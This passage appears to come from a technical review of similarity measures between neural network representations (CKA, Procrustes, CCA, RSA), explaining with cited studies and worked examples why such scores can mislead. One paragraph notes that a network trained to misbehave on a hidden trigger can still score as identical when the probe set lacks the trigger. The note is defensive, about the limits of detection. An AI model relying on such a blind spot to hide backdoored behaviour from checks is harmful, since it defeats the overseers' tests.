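|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues tested this weighting on electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys. They replaced one principal component of a recording with random noise of the same variance and compared the result with the original. CKA fell by the component's share of the summed squared variances, and Procrustes similarity fell by the component's share of the total variance, matching the formulas. Replacing one of the 50 weak signals in the example would lower CKA to 0.9999 and Procrustes similarity to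 0.993.

Cloos and colleagues also used an angular version of the Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π)·arccos(similarity), which makes small differences near 1 easier to see. After the same replacement, the angular score would be 0.93. It ranks pairs of networks in the same order as the ordinary Procrustes similarity.

#### Why trained networks have such directions

Classifiers have to separate the classes in their last hidden layer, so differences between classes probably account for most of the variance there. This would explain why Kornblith and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classifiers shared only about as many directions in that layer as there are classes. Two networks could separate the same classes using different cues.

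Differences in difficulty between features can also make their variances unequal. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that an easy feature, which is a linear function of the input, took up more of the variance in networks' representations than a more complex feature did.

The easy feature may account for more of the variance because networks learn it first. The researchers tested this by training networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, then adding the easy one. The gap in variance narrowed somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated, so difficulty itself seems to matter. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network's second-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy. If two networks represent the same simple features but different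 complex ones, their CKA will mostly reflect the simple ones.

#### Detecting the problem

Measuring how well a linear regression on B's activations predicts each principal component of A, as Cloos and colleagues did, is more informative than comparing CKA with the Procrustes similarity. In the example, if the regression were fitted on half of the photos and tested on the other half, R² would be 1 for brightness and about 0 for each of the other 50 components. The R² values show which directions the networks share, which no single score can do.

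Switching to CCA does not fully solve the problem, because CCA weights noise as heavily as signal. Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which deleting neurons from the linear layers of image classifiers changed the classifiers' behaviour. Procrustes and CKA tracked these changes better than CCA measures did. Only a separate test can show whether a network uses a particular low-variance direction.

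### A few extreme inputs

The strong shared direction in the example came from brightness, which varied across all 10,000 photos. A small group of unusual photos could produce the same variance. Suppose the 50 weak signals stay as they are, but both networks place the same 100 photos about 100 units away from the others in some direction. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, so CKA is again about 0.995. An ordinary activation in this layer has a length of about 7, so the 100 photos are about 14 times as far from the centre as the others. Removing these photos, which are only 1% of the probe set, would lower CKA to about 0.

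#### What moving a group of points does to CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much moving a group of points affects linear CKA. They considered a layer's activations and a copy of them in which only a fraction ρ of the inputs stay in place, while the rest move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

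ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved inputs' mean activation) / (mean squared length of all activations) × √γ

where γ is the participation ratio of the original activations. The case of a single outlier has ρ = 1/n, because moving every input but one is the same, after centring, as moving that one input the other way. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier of ordinary length, the limit is about 0.001. Two layers that are identical except for one input can therefore have a CKA near 0.

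In the theorem, the score falls because only one of the two layers has the moved group. If both layers have the same moved group, the score rises, as in the example with 100 photos. In either case, the moved group adds one very strong direction to a layer's Gram matrix, and CKA mostly reflects whether the other layer has that direction too.

Davari and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data and on a trained network. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, and moved one cube away from the other. No point moved relative to the others in its own cube, but linear CKA and RBF CKA quickly fell below 0.2. With a narrow kernel, RBF CKA did not fall, because it uses only short distances, but it is generally much less informative.

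In the last hidden layer of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, they moved the activations of one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and the moved activations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they were moved much farther.

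#### Extreme inputs in ordinary training

Large image classifiers develop such groups without any manipulation. In very wide or deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers have a CKA near 1 with one another and appear as bright blocks in a heatmap of layer similarities. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small number of images.

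In the layers of a block, the first principal component carries most of the variance, so CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Nguyen and colleagues found that some test images lie orders of magnitude farther along this component than the median image. In one ResNet-164, these images all had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from a different seed they had white backgrounds.

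When Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% most extreme images from the probe set, the block of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. When they filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel, the activations grew even larger, which supports background colour as the cause. The blocks appeared even though the similarity score used an unbiased estimator to correct for chance.

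These high scores are between layers of the same network. The blocks were highly dissimilar between copies trained from different seeds, because different images dominated each copy. The study therefore shows that a CKA near 1 can depend on a small part of the probe set, but not that extreme inputs often raise scores between separate networks. Two networks that happened to react strongly to the same background colour would get a high score for that reason.

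The study also weakens Kornblith and colleagues' argument that high-variance directions deserve more weight because they are similar across seeds. In the large networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the largest component differed most between seeds.

To check for extreme inputs, a researcher can plot how far each input lies along the first principal component of each layer, then recompute the score without the most extreme inputs. A large change means the original score depended on them. Both scores are worth reporting, because the extreme inputs may reflect a feature that the networks represent, such as background colour.

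The same precaution applies to language models when the probe set has one row per token. If both models give the first token of every text much larger activations than the rest, those tokens form a distant group in both layers, and CKA will be high however the models represent the other tokens.

Other scores and kernels reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. In the example with 100 photos, Procrustes similarity is 0.66, but it would be above 0.99 if the photos were ten times further away. Nguyen and colleagues found that RBF and cosine kernels were also affected by the extreme images, but the blocks were weaker than with linear CKA. Training on images with randomly altered colours also weakened the blocks.

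### Scores that training can raise or preserve

Researchers have also used gradient descent to test how much a similarity score can change while a network's behaviour, or the information in its activations, stays the same.

Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.9% accurate and retrained it to keep its outputs close to the original ones while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values.

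| Target | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers made the heatmap of layer similarities resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also gave Wide ResNet-34 networks, whose heatmaps normally show blocks, the heatmap of a narrow network while keeping accuracy above 93%.

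The first and last layers of a classifier almost certainly represent different features, since the last layer has to make the classes easy to separate and the first can do little to separate them. A high CKA between these layers is therefore a clear case of high similarity without shared features. To see how the training had produced it, Davari and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the last hidden layer before and after the training. The training had moved the representations of some images from a single class far away from those of all the other images. This is the same kind of movement that the theorem describes, although nobody had specified it in advance.

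#### Matching brain recordings without the task

Cloos and colleagues optimised activations directly, without a network. They started with random noise, adjusted it by gradient descent until it scored close to 1 against a recording from a monkey's brain, and tested along the way whether a linear classifier could read the variables of the monkey's task from it. In two of the experiments, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, and the classifier had to tell which.

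In one of these experiments, which used recordings from the frontal eye field, the classifier was less accurate on the optimised data than on the recordings even when CKA was close to 1. Unregularised linear regression had the same problem. Variance is again the likely cause. Gradient descent reproduced the strongest principal component first, and the weaker components appeared only at very high CKA scores, whereas angular Procrustes captured them at much lower scores. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the order and timing were almost the same. How quickly each component appears therefore depends mainly on the variances, not on what the neurons encode.

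The score needed for success varied with the similarity measure and the recordings. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level on the recordings. For an experiment with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six similarity measures. The angular Procrustes score had to exceed about 0.5 there, but about 0.8 for the frontal eye field. They also optimised two scores at once and found that the angular Procrustes score could be high only if CKA was high too, while CKA could be high without a high angular Procrustes score.

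The experiments optimised random noise instead of comparing trained networks, and gradient descent on CKA may find solutions that ordinary training would not. They show that a high score is possible without shared features, but they do not measure how often this happens in trained networks. They matter most when someone has trained a model to match another system by maximising a similarity score. A high score then shows that the training worked, and the researcher needs a different test to find out which features the model has.

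#### A case where Procrustes does no better

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores would drop when they changed how a network organises its neurons. They trained 40 small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half had an additional training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. The other 20 were ordinary networks, whose neurons responded to several digits in a graded way. Both types reached about 98.5% accuracy. The researchers then compared each type with the ordinary networks.

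| Measure | Ordinary network | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The measure in the last row treats each neuron as a point, located by its responses to all the inputs, and uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the shapes of the two clouds of points.

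In the specialised networks, neurons that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to one another. These networks were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits, with 28.2% accuracy compared with 31.8%, though the task is very easy by current standards. The similarity scores are probably high because CKA and Procrustes do not depend on the neuron axes, so the two types of network may well share directions, though not neurons. Replacing CKA with Procrustes helps when variance is the problem, but this result shows that it does not help when the networks differ in how specialised their neurons are.

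Bertram and colleagues also found that a small part of a layer can produce a high score. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum when compared with the full population. CKA and representational similarity analysis gave scores close to the maximum even when the researchers picked the neurons at random. A high score between two recordings is therefore weak evidence about what most of the neurons in either one do.

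### Inputs that are already similar

Two photos of a blue sky have similar pixels, so they will probably have similar activations in the first layer of almost any network. This raises the similarity score between two networks, even though the similarity comes from the photos.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of ResNet-18 classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two effectively random networks, made by adding strong noise to every weight of a pretrained network, had a CKA of 0.99. The original pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a lower CKA, 0.95, although they should have much more in common. With only 20 images, chance may have raised both scores.

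Davari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network and one trained on random labels, which could only memorise the images. CKA was relatively high in the early layers, but their filters, the patterns of weights they apply to small patches of an image, looked drastically different across the three networks. Linear classifiers trained on the layers also showed that their features were not equally useful.

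Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. This seems to contradict the result above, but the studies used different architectures, probe sets and ways of making random networks, so the baseline similarity that the inputs create may vary from case to case. An early-layer score therefore needs its own baseline from untrained copies.

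#### Subtracting the inputs' similarity

Cui and colleagues proposed removing the effect of the inputs from the score. The procedure, called deconfounded CKA, has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, for example from their pixel values.
2. For each network's layer, find the multiple of this matrix that best fits the layer's Gram matrix, and subtract it.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from what remains, since a Gram matrix cannot have them, and rescale the result.
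4. Compute CKA between the two remainders.

On the 20 images, subtracting the input effect lowered the score of the two random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the pretrained and fine-tuned pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the second pair now scored higher. An input effect can produce a score of 0.99 by itself. For example, if each layer's Gram matrix is the inputs' Gram matrix plus its own unrelated part whose squared norm is 1% as large, the CKA is 1/1.01, or 0.99, and it drops to 0 after the subtraction.

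In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photos. For each block of layers, they counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. The table gives the share of pairs that scored significantly higher under each method.

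| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Deconfounded CKA, noise | Deconfounded CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deconfounding helped in blocks 3 and 4 but made almost no difference from block 5 onwards. The method may still be working there, because a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10 may have little in common in their deeper layers. But in these layers, the CKA between trained networks was no higher than random networks can reach.

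The correction can also remove similarity that comes from shared features. Brightness, for example, is a simple function of the pixels, so if two networks have both learned to represent it, subtracting the pixels' Gram matrix removes some of the similarity it contributes. The correction also only accounts for similarities between inputs that the chosen description captures. Pixels do not capture, for instance, that animals in photos tend to have both fur and legs.

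#### Different features with the same geometry

Correlations between features in the probe set can make networks that use entirely different cues look alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their example, one system represents how shiny objects are and another represents their shape. If objects in the probe set with similar shininess also have similar shapes, as light bulbs and glossy balloons do, the two systems have nearly the same geometry.

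They then produced the effect in VGG-16 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one classifier on ordinary images and the others on images in which a single pixel, at a fixed position for each class, revealed the class. For one of these other networks, they arranged the ten positions so that classes close together in the ordinary network's activations also had pixels close together in the image. For the rest, they chose positions unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry or opposed to it.

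The pixel-trained networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and at chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects. The ordinary network performed equally well with and without the pixel. On test images with the pixel, representational similarity analysis (nearly equivalent to CKA) gave the ordinary network and the pixel-trained network with matching positions a score close to that of two ordinary networks. The pixel-trained networks with other arrangements scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all of the pixel-trained networks scored low.

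The researchers found the same effect with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. They placed small patches on the images so that the distances between the patches matched the geometry of the recordings, and a network that relied only on these patches scored as high as one trained on natural images.

A confound can raise similarity scores even if it doesn't closely match the geometry of another system. Dujmović and colleagues showed this in a further experiment, in which they positioned the pixels by category alone. Pixels for animate things were close to each other and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these images matched human brain recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random positions gave significantly lower scores. Animals tend to resemble one another in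 colour, texture and shape, so any of these features could reproduce the same category structure. Mimicry is therefore plausible in ordinary data, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it explains any particular published result.

One philosophical reply is that a high score between such networks needs no explanation. On a holist view of meaning, which Laakso and Cottrell's proposal resembles, a representation is defined by its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. But this view doesn't help determine whether both systems detect shape. Holists also have to account for the fact that the pixel-trained network and the ordinary one have the same geometry on one set of images and different geometries on another.

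Deconfounding with pixel values would probably not have exposed the single-pixel networks, because one pixel contributes very little to the similarity of two whole images. Dujmović and colleagues say that they know of no statistical method that completely removes confounds of this kind when the inputs are complex and the confounds are unknown. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they recommend manipulating images "in theoretically motivated ways". For example, to test whether two networks both use shape, a researcher could give each object the texture of another, so that shape and texture are no longer correlated. This only works for confounds that the researcher has thought of.

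### Features that the probe set never activates

A feature that never varies within the probe set has no effect on the score, and one that rarely varies has very little effect. Suppose networks A and B share 64 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and B has one extra neuron that outputs 10 when a photo contains a certain sticker and 0 otherwise. The sticker doesn't affect the other neurons. The score depends on how many photos in the probe set have the sticker.

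| Share of photos with the sticker | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The two networks are the same in every row. If the sticker neuron controls B's output, the networks behave completely differently on photos with the sticker, but a probe set without such photos gives a perfect score. This could matter for safety, for instance if someone has trained a network to misbehave when a trigger appears. If 1 in 10,000 photos contains the sticker, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

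Taking more inputs of the same type does not solve this problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested how many ImageNet images CKA needs to be stable, using between 1 and 40 images for each of 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA settled at about ten images per class, though RBF CKA with a narrow kernel needed more. Linear CKA was also stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. These results suggest that sampling error is small, but random subsets of one dataset all contain similar images, so the score would be just as stable if a feature were missing from ImageNet. As the paper's title indicates, the training objective affects whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another.

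A broader probe set, with drawings, blurred photos and unusual combinations of objects as well as ordinary pictures, can reveal differences that ordinary pictures miss. Testing on blurred digits revealed a difference between Bertram and colleagues' networks that accuracy on clean digits did not. Inputs on which the two networks give different outputs are especially useful, because something in their computations must differ there. For language models, Ding and colleagues' sentences on which shallow word-overlap rules fail serve this purpose. But if the probe set mixes photos and drawings, the difference between the two types may become the strongest direction in both networks, which raises CKA for the same reason as brightness in the 51-neuron example. Computing the score separately for each type of input avoids this.

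A researcher can also construct inputs to expose differences. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) starts with ordinary test images, generates new images that give network A the same activations as the originals (an idea from earlier work), and computes CKA between A and B on the new images. If B represents something that A does not, such as the sticker, the new images can differ from the originals in that respect. B's geometry can then change while A's stays the same, which lowers CKA.

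The method has to run in both directions, because images built from A's activations can reveal features that only B has, but not features that only A has. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, CKA on the constructed images also differed considerably in some cases from the similarity measured by stitching, a test of function that feeds one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another and measures task performance.

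## Low scores between networks whose features are the same

Two networks that represent exactly the same features can score lower than two networks that share only some of theirs, so a higher score does not mean more shared features. For example, suppose that four features (edge, colour, texture and shape) are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and rarely occur together. The first network stores them as opposing pairs in two neurons, with edge minus colour in neuron 1 and texture minus shape in neuron 2. If edge and colour are not in the same image, a ReLU on neuron 1 recovers edge and a ReLU on its negative recovers colour.

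The table compares this network with three others that also store four features in two neurons.

| Neurons of the other network | Features shared | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity and mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge − texture, colour − shape | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Edge − colour, texture − brightness | 3 of 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Edge − colour, brightness − size | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The network in the first row has all four features but pairs them differently. Each of its neurons shares one feature with each neuron of the first network, so all four covariances are 1 or −1 and their squares add up to 4. Every neuron has variance 2, so the denominator of CKA is 8 and the score is 0.5. The network in the second row lacks the shape feature but keeps one pair intact, and it scores higher.

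### CKA between compressed mixtures

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out this effect for any number of features. They model a layer as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features on one input, y lists the activations of m neurons, and A is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per feature. Superposition means that m is smaller than n. They assume the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

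Let A₁ and A₂ be the matrices of two networks that encode the same features. With many inputs, the covariance between the neurons of the two networks is A₁A₂ᵀ, because uncorrelated features contribute only through their own products. Putting this into the formula for CKA that uses neurons instead of inputs gives

CKA ≈ ‖A₁A₂ᵀ‖² / (‖A₁A₁ᵀ‖ · ‖A₂A₂ᵀ‖)

This equals the cosine similarity between the matrices A₁ᵀA₁ and A₂ᵀA₂, which have one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is the strength of a feature, and each other entry is the interference between two features, i.e. the inner product of their directions. So CKA compares how the networks arrange their features, and the feature values don't appear in the formula.

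Superposition therefore lowers CKA only if the two networks arrange their features differently. For example, if both networks store edge, colour and texture features at 120 degrees to one another, every interference term is −1/2 in both networks and CKA is 1.

To predict a value, suppose that the entries of A₁ and A₂ are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrices A₁ᵀA₁ and A₂ᵀA₂ then have the same form as the Gram matrices of two unrelated layers, with features in place of inputs. The calculation for the chance level of CKA therefore carries over and gives

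expected CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1)

The two networks agree on the diagonal because every feature is about equally strong in both, but their interference terms are unrelated. Unlike the chance level, the resulting score does not depend on the size of the probe set, so adding inputs, debiasing it or calibrating it against shuffled inputs does not remove the effect.

### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

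Now suppose each network encodes 1,000 features, but the two networks share only a fraction u of them. Only shared features contribute to the numerator, so the expected CKA is u times the value for identical feature sets.

| Neurons in each network | All 1,000 features shared | 700 shared | 500 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

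Two networks with 100 neurons and identical features score 0.09, while two networks with 500 neurons that share half of their features score 0.17. Any pair of 500-neuron networks that shares more than about 27% of its features scores higher than the 100-neuron pair with identical features.

Switching to another linear score doesn't help. Under the same assumptions, mean squared CCA and the R² of a linear regression are both about 0.10 for the pair with identical features and 0.25 for the pair that shares half its features.

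The narrow networks need not have lost any information. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, features mixed at random can be recovered exactly if the number of neurons is at least a constant times k·ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the most that are active at once. With ten active features out of 1,000, k·ln(n/k) is about 46. The constant is not known in general, so this is only a rule of thumb.

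Liu and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating networks with identical features. They generated 16,384 inputs with 1,000 features, kept only the 2 to 64 largest values on each input, and mixed the features with random matrices. The average scores for linear CKA, representational similarity analysis and regression over 200 pairs of matrices closely matched the predictions. With two active features, the rule of thumb requires only about 12 neurons, and the expected CKA at that width is 0.01.

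In a second set of simulations, each network had 1,000 features, and each pair shared between 70% and 100% of them. One network's width was fixed at three times the rule-of-thumb width, while the other's ranged from that width down to a third of it. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had a narrower second network. With 5% of features active, the formula for unequal widths gives 0.22 for a pair with 70% overlap at the larger width and 0.20 for a pair with full overlap at the smaller one. The example with half-shared features applies the formula outside the range these simulations covered.

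#### How well the model fits trained networks

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that the two networks mix their features independently of each other, which trained networks probably violate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the same inductive biases may arrange their features in similar ways. They also note that some features, such as faces, have dedicated cells in the brains of different individuals and different species. They expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for features that occur together, which violate their assumption that features are uncorrelated, but they have not measured the effect.

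Li and Ni's rotation reproduced 81% of the variation in a ResNet-18 layer from another seed, which suggests that real networks can depart far from the model. Under independent mixing, even the best linear map reproduces only a share m/n of the variation, so 81% would allow at most about 1.2 features per neuron. Either the layer has little superposition, or the two seeds arrange their features similarly, or a few strong shared features carry most of the variance. The last possibility is quite plausible, and the model excludes it by giving every feature equal strength. The formula therefore shows that the ranking can be reversed, but its values are not estimates for real pairs of networks.

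Liu and colleagues also suggest that weaker compression may help to explain why larger models score higher with one another.

### Neuron matching under superposition

Scores that pair individual neurons are even more sensitive to how features are arranged across neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) analyses the score obtained by pairing neurons one to one and averaging the correlations of the best pairing. If each neuron of one network carries a single feature and each neuron of the other mixes q features equally, the correlation of a matched pair is 1/√q, or 0.58 for three features. The Hadamard rotation is the case q = 64, where the correlation is 0.125, so the score can be low without superposition.

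Networks whose neurons each mix the same number of features can also fail to match. Suppose one network's neurons carry features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's carry 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. With equal weights, each neuron correlates at only 0.5 with its best partner.

To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress and reconstruct 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the features each neuron carried could be read from the weights. For the features that both networks represented, almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. So training can give two networks different arrangements of the same features, at least when the networks are this small.

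### Comparing recovered features instead of neurons

If superposition hides shared features, separating the features before comparing the networks should raise the score. Both groups tested this with sparse autoencoders that keep only the k most active dictionary elements on each input.

#### Tests with known features

Liu and colleagues first trained autoencoders with access to the true features. Each compressed 1,024 features into a smaller layer and learned to recover them. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds compressed the same features differently, and the regression R² between their compressed layers fell as the layers got narrower. When the researchers instead predicted one network's neurons from the features recovered from the other, R² stayed near 1 at every width where the rule of thumb allows recovery.

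This follows almost directly from the setup, because the second network's neurons are a linear function of the features. It also tests sharing in only one direction. If the first network had many additional features, its recovered features would predict the second network just as well.

They then trained autoencoders on the activations alone, separately for each network. The two sets of recovered features agreed much more closely than the raw activations did, and their agreement approached the result with known features. These autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which a researcher would not know for a real network.

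Longon and colleagues compared small networks by matching autoencoder elements instead of neurons. This raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8. The researchers suspect that the 8-neuron networks shared too few features. At 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score came close to 1.

#### Tests on trained image models

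Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the evidence is indirect. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet from different seeds, and did the same with two vision transformers. They used soft matching, a form of neuron matching that can split one neuron's match among several partners.

| Model and layer | Effect of replacing neurons with autoencoder elements on the matching score |
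|---|---|
| ResNet50, intermediate | Lower |
| ResNet50, deep | Higher |
| Vision transformer, intermediate | Higher |
| Vision transformer, deep | Higher, by a larger amount |

They attribute the pattern to depth, since features in deeper layers are probably more complex and sparser, and sparse features are easier to store in superposition. In the intermediate ResNet50 layer, the autoencoder's errors may outweigh any benefit.

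In regression, the elements of one network's autoencoder generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's raw neurons did. But when both networks went through an autoencoder, the scores were lower than for raw neurons in every case except the 32-neuron networks. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two autoencoders. Autoencoder elements also improved predictions of people's functional MRI responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of separating existing features.

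Liu and colleagues studied layers of DINO image models, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP image models, which learn to match images with captions. They compared 630 pairs of layers on 10,000 held-out images. For most pairs, the autoencoder elements of one layer predicted the other layer's activations at least as well as the raw activations did.

This is weak evidence for superposition because the autoencoders were trained jointly on both layers, so that the elements computed from one layer had to reconstruct both. The comparison is therefore between a nonlinear map trained to predict the other layer and a linear regression on raw activations. The nonlinear map could predict better even if neither layer had any superposition, because it is more flexible.

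The results on small networks support the theory well, while those on trained models are consistent with it but could have other explanations. None of the tests with autoencoders used CKA, and all of them depend on how reliable the learned dictionaries are.

### Low scores that a linear map can explain

When two networks store the same features as different compressed mixtures, no linear map fully predicts one network's activations from the other's. Low scores can also come from simpler differences, such as extra noise or duplicated neurons. In these cases, a linear map can still predict at least one network's activations from the other's, so regression or CCA can reveal agreement that CKA misses.

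#### Irrelevant activity

Suppose that network A carries ten uncorrelated signals with variance 1, and network B carries the same ten signals plus 90 neurons of independent noise that its output ignores. CKA is

√(10 / (10 + 90v²))

where v is the variance of each noise neuron. It is 0.32 if the noise is as strong as the signals and 0.03 if its variance is ten times as large. With equal variance, a regression from A to B explains only 10% of B's variance, but a regression from B to A explains all of A's.

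Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity to it. A network could have avoided a penalty based on CKA by keeping the reference solution and adding strong irrelevant activity. They proved that with strong noise in many dimensions, CKA falls to the order of √(k/P) for k shared signals and P inputs, which is about 0.03 for ten signals and 10,000 inputs. Scores from representational similarity analysis, and from regression that predicts the new network from the reference, can also fall to nearly 0. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network predicted the reference, which noise does not change, and noted that CCA would avoid the problem too.

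If a feature has to be a property of the input, the noise is not a feature, and A and B have the same features. But if B's 90 extra neurons carried properties of the input that the output ignores, B would have features that A lacks, and the low CKA would partly reflect a real difference.

#### Duplicated and rescaled neurons

The proof in *Contravariance Theory* that CKA can approach 0 between networks that compute the same function uses only two distinct neurons. The first network has M copies of neuron 1 and one copy of neuron 2, and the second has one copy of neuron 1 and M copies of neuron 2. Each network divides the outgoing weight of a copied neuron equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both. If the two neurons are uncorrelated and equally strong, then

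CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

| Copies (M) | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA over the two directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

The networks contain the same neurons but in different numbers of copies, and an invertible linear map connects their layers. Copying a neuron M times multiplies its contribution to the Gram matrix by M, and rescaling has the same effect. With a ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but affects CKA as much as 100 copies would.

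*Contravariance Theory* also suggests correcting the score by counting each distinct neuron once and giving all of them equal strength before computing CKA. If two networks are linearly related at two adjacent layers and meet the paper's other conditions, the corrected score is exactly 1. The correction requires knowing which neurons the next layer uses, because unused neurons could otherwise count as much as used ones.

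Brain recordings can produce the same distortion even when the systems do not differ. If nearby cells respond to similar things, electrodes in one patch over-represent that patch's features. In a layer with 16 patches whose geometries are unrelated and equally strong, a recording from one patch would have a similarity of only 1/√16, or 0.25, to the whole layer.

#### Equal functions with different geometry

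Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much hidden activations can vary while the function stays fixed in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Such a network outputs W₂W₁x for an input x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse gives W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which is the same output. The hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, and their Gram matrix changes too unless Q is a rotation. The hidden activations can also include parts of the input that the output does not need, as long as the second layer cancels them. They can vary so much that the researchers found a network that solved its task while its hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

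Some solutions lack this freedom. Among all networks that solve the task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have hidden activations that are unique up to rotation, so CKA between any two of them is 1. The same is true of the networks that minimise the size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights. But unless the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the hidden activations of the two groups have different geometries, and CKA between a network from one group and a network from the other can be below 1 even though both compute the same function.

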